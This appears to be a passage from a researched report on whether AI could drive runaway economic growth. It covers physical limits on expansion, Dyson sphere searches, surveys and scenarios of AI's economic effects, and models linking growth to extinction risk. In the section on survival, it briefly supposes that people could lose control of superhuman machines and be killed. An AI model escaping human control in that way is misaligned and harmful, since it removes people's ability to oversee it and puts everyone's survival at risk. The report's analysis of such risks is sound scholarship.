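
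The speed of light limits how fast a civilisation can expand to other stars. To support 2% annual growth by occupying new space, a civilisation must enlarge its volume by 2% a year, so its radius must grow by about 0.67% a year. Once the radius reaches 150 light years, the edge must advance at the speed of light. From then on, the volume can grow only with the cube of time, the limit that Sandberg describes.

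Mullan and Haqq-Misra find that if the population kept growing at recent rates, humanity would reach this limit between about 2900 and 3400, after settling only a tiny part of the galaxy. Energy growth of 2.6% a year is even more clearly impossible to sustain. Humanity would use the output of a star by 3140 and of a whole galaxy by 4030, but light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way.

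The speed of light and the supply of matter limit exponential growth in energy use to a few thousand years at most, however good technology becomes. They still allow several more centuries of exponential growth, or linear growth for far longer than human history so far.

### What the absence of Dyson spheres suggests

Other civilisations, if any exist, may have faced the same limits earlier. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with energy collectors, an arrangement now called a Dyson sphere or Dyson swarm. The collectors would absorb starlight and give off the energy as heat. If they were at about 300 kelvins, near room temperature, the star would look unusually bright in infrared.

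Astronomers have looked for this signature in data from several space telescopes. Gurovich lists surveys from 2009, 2014 and 2024, none of which led to a confirmed Dyson sphere. Mullan and Haqq-Misra report that searches for galaxies full of Dyson spheres also found none.

These results add to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people see no sign of other civilisations in such an old galaxy. *The Search for Technosignatures* calculates that a civilisation travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could have crossed the Milky Way 4,500 times since the Earth formed. It also cites an estimate that three-quarters of the stars in the part of the galaxy suitable for life are older than the Sun. The review disagrees with some scientists who conclude from such arguments that humanity is alone, because nobody has yet searched systematically for most possible traces of other civilisations.

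In 2009, Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum proposed the sustainability solution as one answer to the Fermi paradox. They suggested that civilisations that grow for too long destroy themselves before anyone can detect them, and that the survivors are those that limited their growth. Mullan and Haqq-Misra find this a "compelling possibility", since reaching Type I on a planet appears either to cause dangerous warming or to require a vast area of solar collectors.

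Gurovich offers a related answer from the group of explanations that the astronomer Milan Ćirković calls "logistic", in the sense of logistics rather than the logistic curve. In these explanations civilisations exist, but becoming and staying visible across the galaxy is too demanding. Gurovich argues that a civilisation whose energy use grows like ours would never reach Type II, and claims support from two independent arguments, Balbi and Lingam's on waste heat and Haqq-Misra and colleagues' on luminosity.

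Together, the three arguments are weaker than this suggests. The first depends on extrapolating linear growth to other civilisations, although an exponential fits our own record equally well. Waste heat limits what a civilisation can do on its planet, but a Dyson sphere would release its heat in space. The luminosity limit only rules out capturing all of a star's useful energy, and a structure that captured half of it would still be easy to see.

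Life or intelligence may also be very rare. The *Introduction* (2019) to a collection of papers on the detectability of Earth's future accepts that the silence may mean extraterrestrial intelligence does not exist. In Robin Hanson's terms, a "Great Filter" prevents nearly all dead matter from developing into a civilisation that spreads through space, and humanity may already have passed it or may still face it.

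*The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) proposes that the Great Filter lies ahead of us and consists of depopulation. Falling birth rates could end a civilisation quietly, and the Empty Planet model shows how progress might fade at the same time. But to explain why we have detected no other civilisations, depopulation would have to stop nearly every one in the galaxy, and a few decades of low fertility in one species are very weak evidence that it does.

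How much the searches can establish depends on how many civilisations arose nearby. If N civilisations arose close enough for astronomers to notice, and each had an independent chance q of building a lasting Dyson sphere, the chance of finding none is (1 − q)^N. With ten civilisations, that chance is 0.1% if q is 50% and 35% if q is 10%. If N is zero, it is 100% whatever the value of q.

The searches are therefore evidence against a galaxy in which civilisations are common and most of them reach Type II, including through a singularity, if runaway growth usually led to much higher energy use. But they cannot determine whether N or q is small, or why q would be small. A civilisation that levelled off at three times our present energy use and one that died out before leaving its planet would both leave their star looking normal, so finding nothing does not favour either explanation.

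Signals from an old civilisation with modest energy use would be evidence that levelling off can work, while abandoned machines around a dead world would point towards extinction. Mullan and Haqq-Misra note that a civilisation whose solar collectors reflect as much light as the ground beneath them may be practically undetectable from another star. But some traces of civilisations that use a lot of energy could long outlast their makers, so the first civilisation discovered might well be one that failed, even if most survive.

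## What forecasters and scenario studies expect

Physics allows more than one kind of growth over the coming centuries, so some researchers have asked people what they expect, and others have built scenarios, which are detailed descriptions of possible futures. A survey measures beliefs, which are evidence about the future only if the respondents know something relevant to it. A scenario shows what would follow from its assumptions, but not how likely those assumptions are.

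### Surveys of experts and the public

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarises a survey of 69 leading economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters (people with exceptionally accurate forecasting records) and 401 members of the public. They answered between October 2025 and February 2026.

The researchers described three scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked four groups how likely each was. In the slow scenario, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026), AI is a capable assistant to humans. In the rapid scenario, AI systems surpass people at many cognitive and physical tasks. The groups gave the rapid scenario probabilities between 13% and 18%.

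In the working paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median respondent in every group expects American GDP to grow by 2.5% a year. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run.

The forecasts stayed moderate even when respondents had to assume rapid AI progress. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports growth forecasts of 3.3 to 3.5% from the economists and 3.7 to 5.3% from the AI experts in that case. An economist who became certain of rapid progress would therefore raise their growth forecast by only about one percentage point. The economists are cautious mostly about how the economy will respond to AI, and much less about AI itself. They point out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to affect measured productivity.

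InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026) notes that the survey showed respondents historical data, which may have pulled their answers towards past growth rates. A median also leaves out unlikely outcomes. Someone who expects growth of 2.5% may still see a 10% chance of explosive growth.

The press article *Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy* (Pethokoukis, 2026) reports that about 80% of the respondents in every group expected the world to have changed little by the end of 2030. This may be a loose version of the scenario results, since the groups gave slow and moderate progress a combined probability of 82 to 87%. If so, it is misleading, because an average probability of 80% does not mean that 80% of respondents agreed, and moderate progress would still be a substantial advance in AI. The average economist gave moderate or rapid progress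 a combined probability of 61%.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from the same institute's regular panel. In April and May 2026, the institute asked the panel how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised for technologies. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave a probability of 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. If every singularity counts as level 10, the experts' average probability of one by 2040 is at most 11%.

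The panel also forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI). The survey defined it as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th percentile of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% probability that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050. Together, these answers imply about a 40% chance by 2050. AGI would not necessarily cause a singularity, as the growth models show, but it would remove many of the bottlenecks in cognitive work.

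The panel's expectations have been rising but may still have been too low on at least one question. The experts expected the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, with more than seven months of the year left. All these surveys came before the mathematical results of autumn 2026. Respondents might now expect faster AI progress, but based on the economists' figures, this would change their growth forecasts only slightly.

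### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic published three scenarios for the American economy. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents them as a way to compare different assumptions and attaches no probabilities to them. In its model, the effect of AI on output depends mainly on the share of all tasks that AI can affect, the share of those tasks for which people use it, and the gain in productivity when they do.

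| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of these done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity on tasks done with AI | 1.35 times | 1.57 times | 2.2 times |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the year to January 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Workers' share of income | 59% | 56% | 45% |

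Without AI, the model economy grows by 2% a year. The scenarios diverge widely because the three quantities are multiplied together. Each is about two and a half to three times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one (measuring the productivity gain in logarithms), and their product is 20 times as large. Moderate disagreements about each quantity can therefore lead to large disagreements about growth.

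Growth of 15% in this model is the steep part of a sigmoid, although it looks like the start of a singularity. Korinek and colleagues assume that both the reach and the use of AI follow logistic curves, with all cognitive work as the ceiling. Their projections end in 2030. If the curves of the extreme scenario continued, people would be using AI for about 90% of cognitive work by the start of 2033, up from roughly half three years earlier. Most of the growth from spreading AI to new tasks would then be over, and growth would slow unless there were further gains on each task, robots or faster research.

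The model could not produce a singularity under any assumptions, because it omits important feedback between research and automation. Even in the extreme scenario, faster research adds only 0.6% to the stock of ideas by 2030, a figure Korinek and colleagues consider a likely lower bound. The scenarios can therefore show how much growth AI adoption alone could cause, but they are not evidence against runaway growth.

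Anthropic sells the technology that the scenarios describe, so it has an interest in how important people think AI will be. It also published results that reflect badly on its product, such as unemployment of nearly 18% among cognitive workers in the extreme scenario. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lists criticisms from outside economists who read a draft. Some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, others thought the modest one understated effects that are already visible, and more than one believed the model underestimates how much AI could speed up technological progress.

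In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), the economist Diane Coyle makes a different objection, that studies of this kind examine how much more AI would let the economy produce but seldom what people would want the extra output for. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that their model leaves out the possibility that job losses reduce spending and so cause further job losses.

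To see which scenario the public expects, the researchers surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. They asked five things:

- when AI will do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional;
- how much people will use it for the tasks it can do;
- how much time it will save;
- whether it will work alone or with a person;
- how long a displaced worker will need to find a job in a new occupation.

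The median respondent expected AI to handle six of the eight tasks by 2030, but expected people to use it for only 40% of what it could do. Opinions varied widely, with 39% expecting AI to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2030 and 40% thinking it never would.

When the researchers put each person's answers into the model, the median result was growth of 5.3% in 2030, close to the substantial scenario. About 10% of respondents had views in line with the extreme scenario. The 5.3% covers only the 3,259 people who answered all five questions, fewer than a third of respondents, and none of them forecast that figure themselves. Members of the public whom the Forecasting Research Institute asked about growth directly gave a median of 2.5%. The surveys took place months apart and covered different periods, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, the public seems to expect AI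 abilities that would produce about twice as much growth in Anthropic's model as the public itself forecasts. Either the public underestimates what such abilities would do, or the model leaves out obstacles that people have in mind.

### Forecasts of double-digit growth

Some people in the AI industry expect much faster growth. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, collect several forecasts. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that AI could raise growth to about 10 to 15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that growth could reach 30% a year or more in the coming decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to expect economic doublings in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas interpret as growth of 100% a year.

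Moll and Imas suggest judging such forecasts by the level of output they imply. The table does this for 15 years of steady growth.

| Forecast | Yearly growth | Output after 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Median respondent in the 2026 survey | 2.5% | 1.4 times |
| Moll and Imas's baseline | 4–5% | 1.8–2.1 times |
| Amodei | 10–15% | 4–8 times |
| Aschenbrenner | 30% | 51 times |
| Douglas | 100% | 33,000 times |

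The comparison shows how extreme the last two forecasts are. But people's sense of a plausible level also comes from past growth, so finding a number hard to imagine is only weak evidence against it.

Moll and Imas are very optimistic about AI's abilities and accept that standard growth theory allows an explosion. Their claim is that growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and that 4 to 5% is a more reasonable baseline. They argue that double-digit growth requires five assumptions to hold together:

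1. Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on whatever machines produce. If they spend more on personal care, scarce land or anything else that still needs human work, those sectors limit growth.
3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI does not enable cyberattacks that destroy much of the gain.
5. Technology itself improves explosively because AI automates research.

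The first two assumptions, which combine slow adoption with the weak-links argument, are the strongest part of the case, and both have good historical support. The fifth may not be necessary, because Erdil and Besiroglu found that sufficiently cheap digital workers could produce growth above 30% without new ideas. Cyberattacks would have to be very damaging to matter, since lowering growth from 15% to 10% would take an additional loss of about 5% of output every year.

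Double-digit growth is less likely because it requires five assumptions to hold at once, but how much less likely depends on whether they are linked. If each had an independent probability of 70%, the probability of all five holding would be only 17%. But AI that could automate research would probably also speed up automation elsewhere and find new uses for the output, which would raise the joint probability.

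Moll has also bet on the outcome. In the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and the investor Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if American GDP per person, adjusted for inflation, rises by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. Growth counts only from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession would not qualify. At these odds, the bet favours MacAskill's side if the probability of such growth is above 20%. By November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had joined MacAskill's side and Robin Hanson the other, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026).

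The odds are only a rough guide to what the participants believe. A growth explosion would make people much richer, so the winnings would be worth less to them, and MacAskill's side may need a probability well above 20% to find the bet attractive. The outcome also will not establish whether a singularity is coming, because one year of 15% growth could be a temporary spurt and a singularity could still begin after 2033.

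EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reports Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's argument that American GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 under conditions resembling a singularity, a prospect he called outlandish. The figure matches the $44.4 trillion in the extreme scenario from an Anthropic project that Clark helped direct, so it should not count as an independent forecast.

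Clark also uses the term more loosely than this report does. An economy of $44 trillion would be about a third larger than the same economy without AI. Anthropic believes that reaching it would probably require AI systems that improve themselves, but the model treats their abilities as an input and does not calculate how they improve. Growth of 15% would be part of a singularity only if the feedback were strong enough to keep raising the growth rate.

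### Why the two sides do not converge

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament to test whether economists and technologists would eventually agree if they had good reasons to listen to each other. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts. One question was whether world output would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100. Participants had to explain their reasoning, saw each other's arguments, and could earn rewards by predicting the other group's answers.

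Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the superforecasters' median probability fell from 5% to 2.5%, while the AI experts' stayed at 25%. In a later study, 22 people with opposing views on AI spent 20 to 80 hours each learning to summarise the other side's arguments to its satisfaction. Their forecasts did not converge either.

The gap in the tournament is less certain than it looks, because only five AI specialists answered the growth question at the time. In a questionnaire afterwards, 23 specialists gave a median of 5%, close to the 3% from 78 superforecasters. The later study is better evidence of a lasting disagreement because its participants' views did not converge, although it was mainly about the risks of AI.

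The Asterisk essay, by a sceptic of explosive growth, attributes the stalemate to weak arguments and different starting beliefs. For example, Jones and Tonetti's model can produce either runaway or ordinary growth, depending on inputs that nobody has measured well, so readers have little reason to change their minds.

Two rational people can see the same weak evidence about explosive growth and still disagree. Suppose a sceptic gives explosive growth a probability of 3% and a believer gives it 25%, and both learn something that is twice as likely if an explosion is coming than if it isn't. The sceptic should move to about 6% and the believer to 40%, which widens the gap between them from 22 to about 34 percentage points. If the evidence were a hundred times as likely instead of twice, they should move from their original estimates to about 76% and 97%.

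People's starting beliefs depend partly on which history they consider relevant. A century and a half of American growth near 2% suggests AI will change little, while the long acceleration in Roodman's data suggests another jump is possible. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* adds that the two sides weigh bottlenecks very differently.

### The record of productivity forecasts

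Professional forecasters expect little change, and their past accuracy helps show how far to trust that expectation. The Survey of Professional Forecasters has collected ten-year forecasts of American productivity growth since 1992, and Kishor compares them with actual growth.

From 1992 to 1998, the forecasters predicted that productivity would grow 1.5% a year, but it then grew 2.1% to 2.7%. They had reason to be cautious, because the official figures available in early 1997 put growth over the previous decade at only 0.7%. They did not react to the internet boom until 2000. In 2004 they forecast 2.5%, but growth over the next ten years fell to 1.3%. In February 2023, in the first survey after the release of ChatGPT, they lowered the forecast to 1.3%, and it did not begin to rise towards its present 1.8% until a year later.

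The forecasters follow the recent past and miss turning points in both directions. They were too optimistic in 2004, and they would probably have predicted something near 1.8% whether or not a boom was about to begin. Their forecast is therefore equally weak evidence for and against a boom.

The largest past forecasting error was about 1.2 percentage points a year over a decade. The present forecast would have to be wrong by roughly twice as much for GDP to grow by 4 to 5% a year, so even Moll and Imas's cautious baseline would be a greater surprise than the internet boom. But the record contains only one boom and one slowdown, which is too little to establish how large an error can be.

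Government forecasters have the same difficulty. The US Congressional Budget Office more than doubled its ten-year productivity forecast between 1997 and 2001, when much of the boom was over. The office first included a productivity gain from AI in its main projection in February 2026, according to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*.

Forecasters also do poorly at predicting single events. Mouynes (2026), in *Scoring a decade of Wall Street and political-risk forecasts*, graded 135 outlooks for the year ahead and found that only 16% named the event that went on to move markets. If experts seldom foresee the main event of the coming year, neither their dates for a singularity decades away nor their assurances that none will occur deserve much confidence.

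### Ten scenarios for the next thousand years

Forecasting records don't help with predictions centuries ahead, because no forecaster has lived long enough to check one. For *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, the astrobiologist Jacob Haqq-Misra and colleagues instead built scenarios for Earth a thousand years from now. They wanted to give astronomers a wider range of civilisations to look for than Kardashev's types, which are all based on steady growth in energy use.

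The researchers began by listing basic features of a future society. Its resources are either scarce or not, it is ruled by one person, a few people, everyone or nobody, and its social structure is either hierarchical or distributed. These choices give 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 combinations. The researchers combined this list with a second one covering technology, removed combinations they judged contradictory or implausible, and merged similar ones until ten scenarios remained. They then worked out what people in each scenario would need and what technology would meet those needs.

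| Course of civilisation | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Stable, with no growth | 3 |
| Stable after a collapse | 2 |
| Alternating growth and collapse | 1 |
| Continuing growth, but not rapid | 3 |
| Rapid growth | 1 |

Of the ten scenarios, only the one with rapid growth could lead to expansion to other stars. Up to nine could represent steady states that last much longer than a thousand years. Growth and technical skill also do not always go together. Three of the scenarios include large-scale technology, yet the light from Earth's atmosphere would look the same from afar as it did before farming began.

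Haqq-Misra and colleagues state that they make no claim about how likely any scenario is. Rapid growth occurs in one of their ten scenarios, but this does not mean it has a probability of 10%, because the number of scenarios of each type depends on which features the researchers listed and which combinations they merged. If they had divided the rapid-growth scenario into a peaceful and a warlike version, rapid growth would have made up two of eleven scenarios without becoming any more likely.

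The exercise shows that a technological civilisation without growth can be described in some detail without obvious contradiction. This counts against the view that technology must either keep growing or collapse. The result is modest, because the researchers themselves judged which combinations were consistent, and a consistent society could still be impossible to reach from the present one. They also left out futures in which humanity dies out, so its survival in all ten scenarios is an assumption of the method.

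## Does survival depend on a singularity?

Haqq-Misra and colleagues assumed that humanity would survive, but whether a civilisation would last without a singularity needs a separate argument. Good thought in 1965 that humanity's survival depended on building an ultra-intelligent machine early. But a singularity and human extinction could each happen with or without the other.

| | Humanity survives | Humanity dies out |
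|---|---|---|
| Singularity | Superhuman machines help people to control the remaining dangers | People lose control of the machines, or someone uses them to kill everyone |
| No singularity | The dangers stay small, or people reduce them through ordinary progress | A nuclear war, an engineered disease or some other disaster eventually happens |

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) covers the upper row, with scenarios for very powerful AI that range from abundance to extinction. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), Bostrom argues that a superintelligent machine could help people reduce other risks, because it would be better than them at strategy and invention, but that its actions might also decide whether humanity has a future at all. For the lower right cell, his examples include a designed virus that spreads like influenza and kills like HIV, which would not require runaway growth. Every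 human generation so far has lived in the lower left cell.

Good's claim is true only if that lower left cell is practically impossible in the long run. Showing that a world without a singularity is dangerous does not prove this. Testing the weaker claim that a singularity would improve the odds of survival requires comparing the two rows, and the result depends on how long humanity must survive.

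### Four long-term trajectories

Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, sort the possible futures into four types:

- **Status quo:** civilisation stays broadly as it is, with no radical change in its state or its trends.
- **Catastrophe:** one or more events do it serious harm, up to and including extinction.
- **Technological transformation:** radical breakthroughs put it on a different course.
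- **Astronomical:** it expands beyond the Earth.

The types can overlap, since a breakthrough could lead to a catastrophe or to expansion into space. The third type includes both a singularity and a transformation that takes a thousand years.

Baum and colleagues doubt that the status quo can last into the distant future. The Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable in a few hundred million to a few billion years. Mass extinctions have been frequent enough that a civilisation like ours would probably not last a billion years anyway. Technology and society are also changing quickly, and farming and industry have already transformed civilisation.

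The Sun and mass extinctions matter only over many millions of years, so the status quo could last far longer than recorded history. Rapid change and past transformations suggest it will end sooner, but do not imply that the next transformation will be sudden or self-reinforcing. Baum and colleagues also accept that they may be underestimating how durable the present civilisation is.

A catastrophe would not necessarily cause extinction. An earlier study by Tonn and MacGregor, which Baum and colleagues find convincing, concluded that a series of disasters would be unlikely to kill everyone unless one of them was enough to do so by itself. Estimates of the smallest population that could survive in the long run range from 150 to 40,000 people. Some genetic evidence suggests that the human population once fell to between 1,000 and 3,000, and perhaps only 70 people first settled the Americas.

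Survivors might also rebuild. They would inherit books, tools and productive crops that the first farmers lacked, although the crops might die out if nobody tended them. Climate could be an obstacle, because farming may need an unusually stable warm period. Humans with modern mental abilities have probably lived through three warm periods and developed farming in only one. But greenhouse gases may extend the present warm period by 30,000 to 500,000 years.

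A rebuilt civilisation would face many of the old dangers again. Bostrom doubts that the cycle of collapse and rebuilding could repeat forever, because its cause would have to be strong enough to bring down every advanced society but never kill everyone. Eventually one civilisation would probably either last or die out.

### The hazard rate decides how long humanity lasts

The hazard rate is the chance per year that humanity dies out, given that it has survived so far. If H is the sum of the yearly hazards over some period, the chance of surviving that period is

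S = e^(−H)

At a constant hazard of 0.1% a year, a civilisation has about a 37% chance (e^(−1)) of surviving 1,000 years and about a 1 in 22,000 chance (e^(−10)) of surviving 10,000 years.

If the annual hazard starts at 0.1% but falls by 1% a year, all future hazards add up to 0.001/0.01 = 0.1. The chance of surviving indefinitely is then e^(−0.1), or about 90%. The table shows three other paths that start from the same hazard.

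| Hazard rate | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | 0 |
| Falls by 0.1% a year | 91% | 53% | 37% | 37% |
| Falls by 1% a year | 94% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Halves by year 100, falls to a third by year 200, a quarter by year 300, and so on | 93% | 79% | 63% | 0 |
| Stays at 0.1% for a century, then drops to one in a million | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 |

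Humanity can survive forever only if the hazard keeps falling fast enough for its total over time to stay finite, but surviving for 10,000 years requires much less. In the last row, the hazard drops only once, after a century, and humanity is still about as likely to survive 10,000 years as it is with a steady decline of 1% a year.

This calculation doesn't specify how people reduce the hazard. They could dismantle weapons, detect new diseases sooner or avoid wars. A decline of 1% a year only requires them to halve the hazard every 69 years. Runaway technology might reduce it faster, but the calculation doesn't require it.

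The starting value of 0.1% is more a convention than a measurement, and matches an often-cited figure from the economist Nicholas Stern. Bostrom reports that the philosopher John Leslie put the chance of extinction within five centuries at 30%, which is an average hazard of 0.07% a year. The astronomer Martin Rees gave humanity no better than even odds of surviving this century, which is an average hazard of at least about 0.7% a year. Bostrom warns that people who think the danger is great may be more likely to write books about it.

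Uncertainty about the hazard improves the long-run odds of survival. Suppose the annual hazard is constant and equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.001%. The chance of surviving 10,000 years is then about 45%, nearly all of it from the possibility that the hazard is 0.001%. Extinction is nearly certain, as in the first row, only if we are sure that the hazard is 0.1% and will never fall.

### What 200,000 years of survival can establish

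Natural hazards are easier to estimate, because humanity has a long record of surviving them. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) asked which extinction rates are compatible with that record. If the yearly rate is μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). A rate of 1 in 14,000 would give our species about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years, so the true natural rate is almost certainly lower.

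| Record used | Chance of surviving that long at this rate | Upper limit on natural extinction, per year |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | one in a million | 1 in 14,000 |
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | one in ten | 1 in 87,000 |
| The genus *Homo*, 2 million years | one in ten | 1 in 870,000 |

The record could be misleading, because only a species that has survived can study its own past. If science had to take 200,000 years to develop, any species that developed it would have survived that long, however dangerous its world was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such a fixed delay implausible. When they assume instead that scientific ability can arise by chance at any time, the limits rise by less than a factor of two. The typical lifespans of mammal species and of other human species are also consistent with the limits.

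For nearly all of this time, growth was close to zero. Hanson estimates that output doubled about once every 224,000 years in the hunting era. Slow growth is therefore not deadly in itself, and a plateau need not mean extinction. Widdowson, in *Can Humanity Escape the Earth?*, gives Australia as another example, saying that its population and technology stayed level for thousands of years before Europeans arrived.

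But those societies had no weapons that could destroy the world. The limits apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined over human history. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues illustrate the difference with the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war between one in three and one in two. If only one nuclear war in a thousand killed everyone, the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the highest limit in the table.

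The record since the first nuclear weapons is too short to set a similar limit. A hazard of 0.1% a year would have given humanity a 92% chance of surviving the 81 years since 1945, and even 1% a year would have given it a 44% chance. If we exclude only hazards that would have left less than a one-in-ten chance of survival, the record rules out only those above 2.8% a year. Evidence from the distant past can therefore show that people can live without growth, but not that they can live indefinitely with modern technology.

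### Can a plateau last, and is it safe?

Bostrom argues that a permanent plateau is unlikely. If technology stopped near its present level, humanity would, by coincidence, have reached its final condition during a period of exceptionally fast change. A somewhat higher plateau avoids this coincidence but needs a cause. Physical laws seem to allow far more advanced technology. If reaching it takes many difficult but feasible steps, the difficulty would explain slow progress but not a permanent stop. Bostrom allows one exception, in which further progress requires extremely complex systems that people cannot develop by trial and error or test in parts.

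Jones's Empty Planet model is another exception. Progress in the model approaches a ceiling because the population shrinks, even though every further step is feasible. Bostrom's argument is stronger against a plateau in a large and stable population. Even then, it supports continued progress at any speed, including linear growth, and not a singularity in particular.

If a plateau is temporary, it matters whether it ends in renewed progress or extinction. Suppose that each year there is a 0.1% chance of extinction and a 1% chance that progress resumes. Extinction then comes first in about 9% of cases. If the yearly chance of renewed progress is only 0.1%, extinction comes first half the time.

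Bostrom (2009) also argues that if living conditions were frozen as they are now, "Malthus would eventually be vindicated". Evolution would favour people who had more children, until population growth used up the gains in living standards. This would make a plateau poorer and more crowded, but would not necessarily end it in extinction.

William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that stagnation is dangerous at an unsustainable level of technology. A society stuck with the technology of the 1920s would have kept burning fossil fuels, unable to develop good alternatives. A society stuck at a level where it can engineer diseases but not defend against them would face that danger every year. Aschenbrenner makes the point more strongly in *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)*, writing that "it is stagnation that is risky".

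The strength of this argument depends on whether better defences require further technological progress, as cleaner energy did. Some dangers can shrink without it, for example if countries destroy their weapons or control dangerous materials more strictly. Risk could therefore fall even if technology stopped advancing, although people would have fewer ways to respond to new threats.

### Why faster growth might lower the total risk

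Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, turn the case against stagnation into a model. They include in "catastrophe" any permanent loss of human welfare as complete as extinction. In their simplest version, the hazard depends only on the level of technology, A. Total risk is then

H = ∫ δ(A)/v(A) dA

where δ(A) is the yearly hazard at level A and v(A) is the speed at which technology passes through that level. Doubling the speed halves the time spent at each dangerous level, and so halves the total risk if that risk is finite. If technology stops at any level with a constant positive hazard, catastrophe eventually becomes certain.

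This version does not explain why advanced technology should ever become safe. In the next one, people choose how much consumption to give up for safety:

C = A·x

δ = δ̄·A^α·x^β

Here C is consumption and x is the share of possible consumption that people keep. α measures how fast the hazard rises with technology, β measures how much it falls when people accept a lower x, and the constant δ̄ sets the overall scale. As people become richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they spend a growing share on safety. The hazard therefore rises at first and then falls, a pattern Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the similar curve for pollution.

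In their main simulation, technology grows by 2% a year. The hazard is now about 0.1%, peaks in about 25 years and then declines towards zero. Without a singularity, the chance of surviving indefinitely is 65%. If ten years of progress arrived at once, that chance would rise by only 0.7 percentage points.

The same model is much less favourable to linear growth. If technology grows in proportion to t^k, long-run survival is possible only if

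k > (β + γ − 1)/((β − α)(γ − 1))

where γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use α = 1, β = 2 and γ = 1.5, so k must be greater than 5. Linear growth has a k of 1. The hazard would then fall so slowly that each halving would take until 32 times as many years had passed, and the total risk would be infinite.

Philippon's linear TFP does slightly better, because potential consumption then grows roughly as t^1.43, but this is still far below the threshold. Linear growth would be enough if γ and β were both 4, but it is never enough for a γ of 2 or less, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard as standard.

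This is a serious argument against relying on linear growth, but it assumes that safety comes entirely from wealth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which policies and tools improve with time, regardless of wealth, so the hazard is A/(1 + t)². If technology, A, grows in proportion to (1 + t)^k, total risk is finite only when k is below 1. Linear growth (k = 1) is then slightly too fast, and exponential growth makes catastrophe certain. Whether slow growth is safe therefore depends on what makes people safer, which neither calculation can establish.

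### Objections to the case for speed

The Kuznets curve requires governments to act on people's growing wish for safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) finds that standard economic models predict a shift towards safety in richer societies and seem consistent with data, including on health care. But people can buy their own health care, whereas preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic requires countries to cooperate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk. They think this figure greatly understates all safety efforts, but also cite Shulman and Thornley's argument that policy is far from optimal.

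Rivalry between countries could keep the hazard high however rich people become. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an earlier version of the model, points out that countries may develop dangerous weapons because they fear conquest. Higher consumption does not remove that fear. The objection is strong because the leading military powers are already rich.

According to a *Summary* of the paper *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad objected that the earlier version tied risk to consumption, while the most worrying dangers seem to come from technology. In the 2024 model the hazard depends directly on technology, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe answers the criticism. It does answer the technical point, but the hazard still falls only if people choose to spend money on safety.

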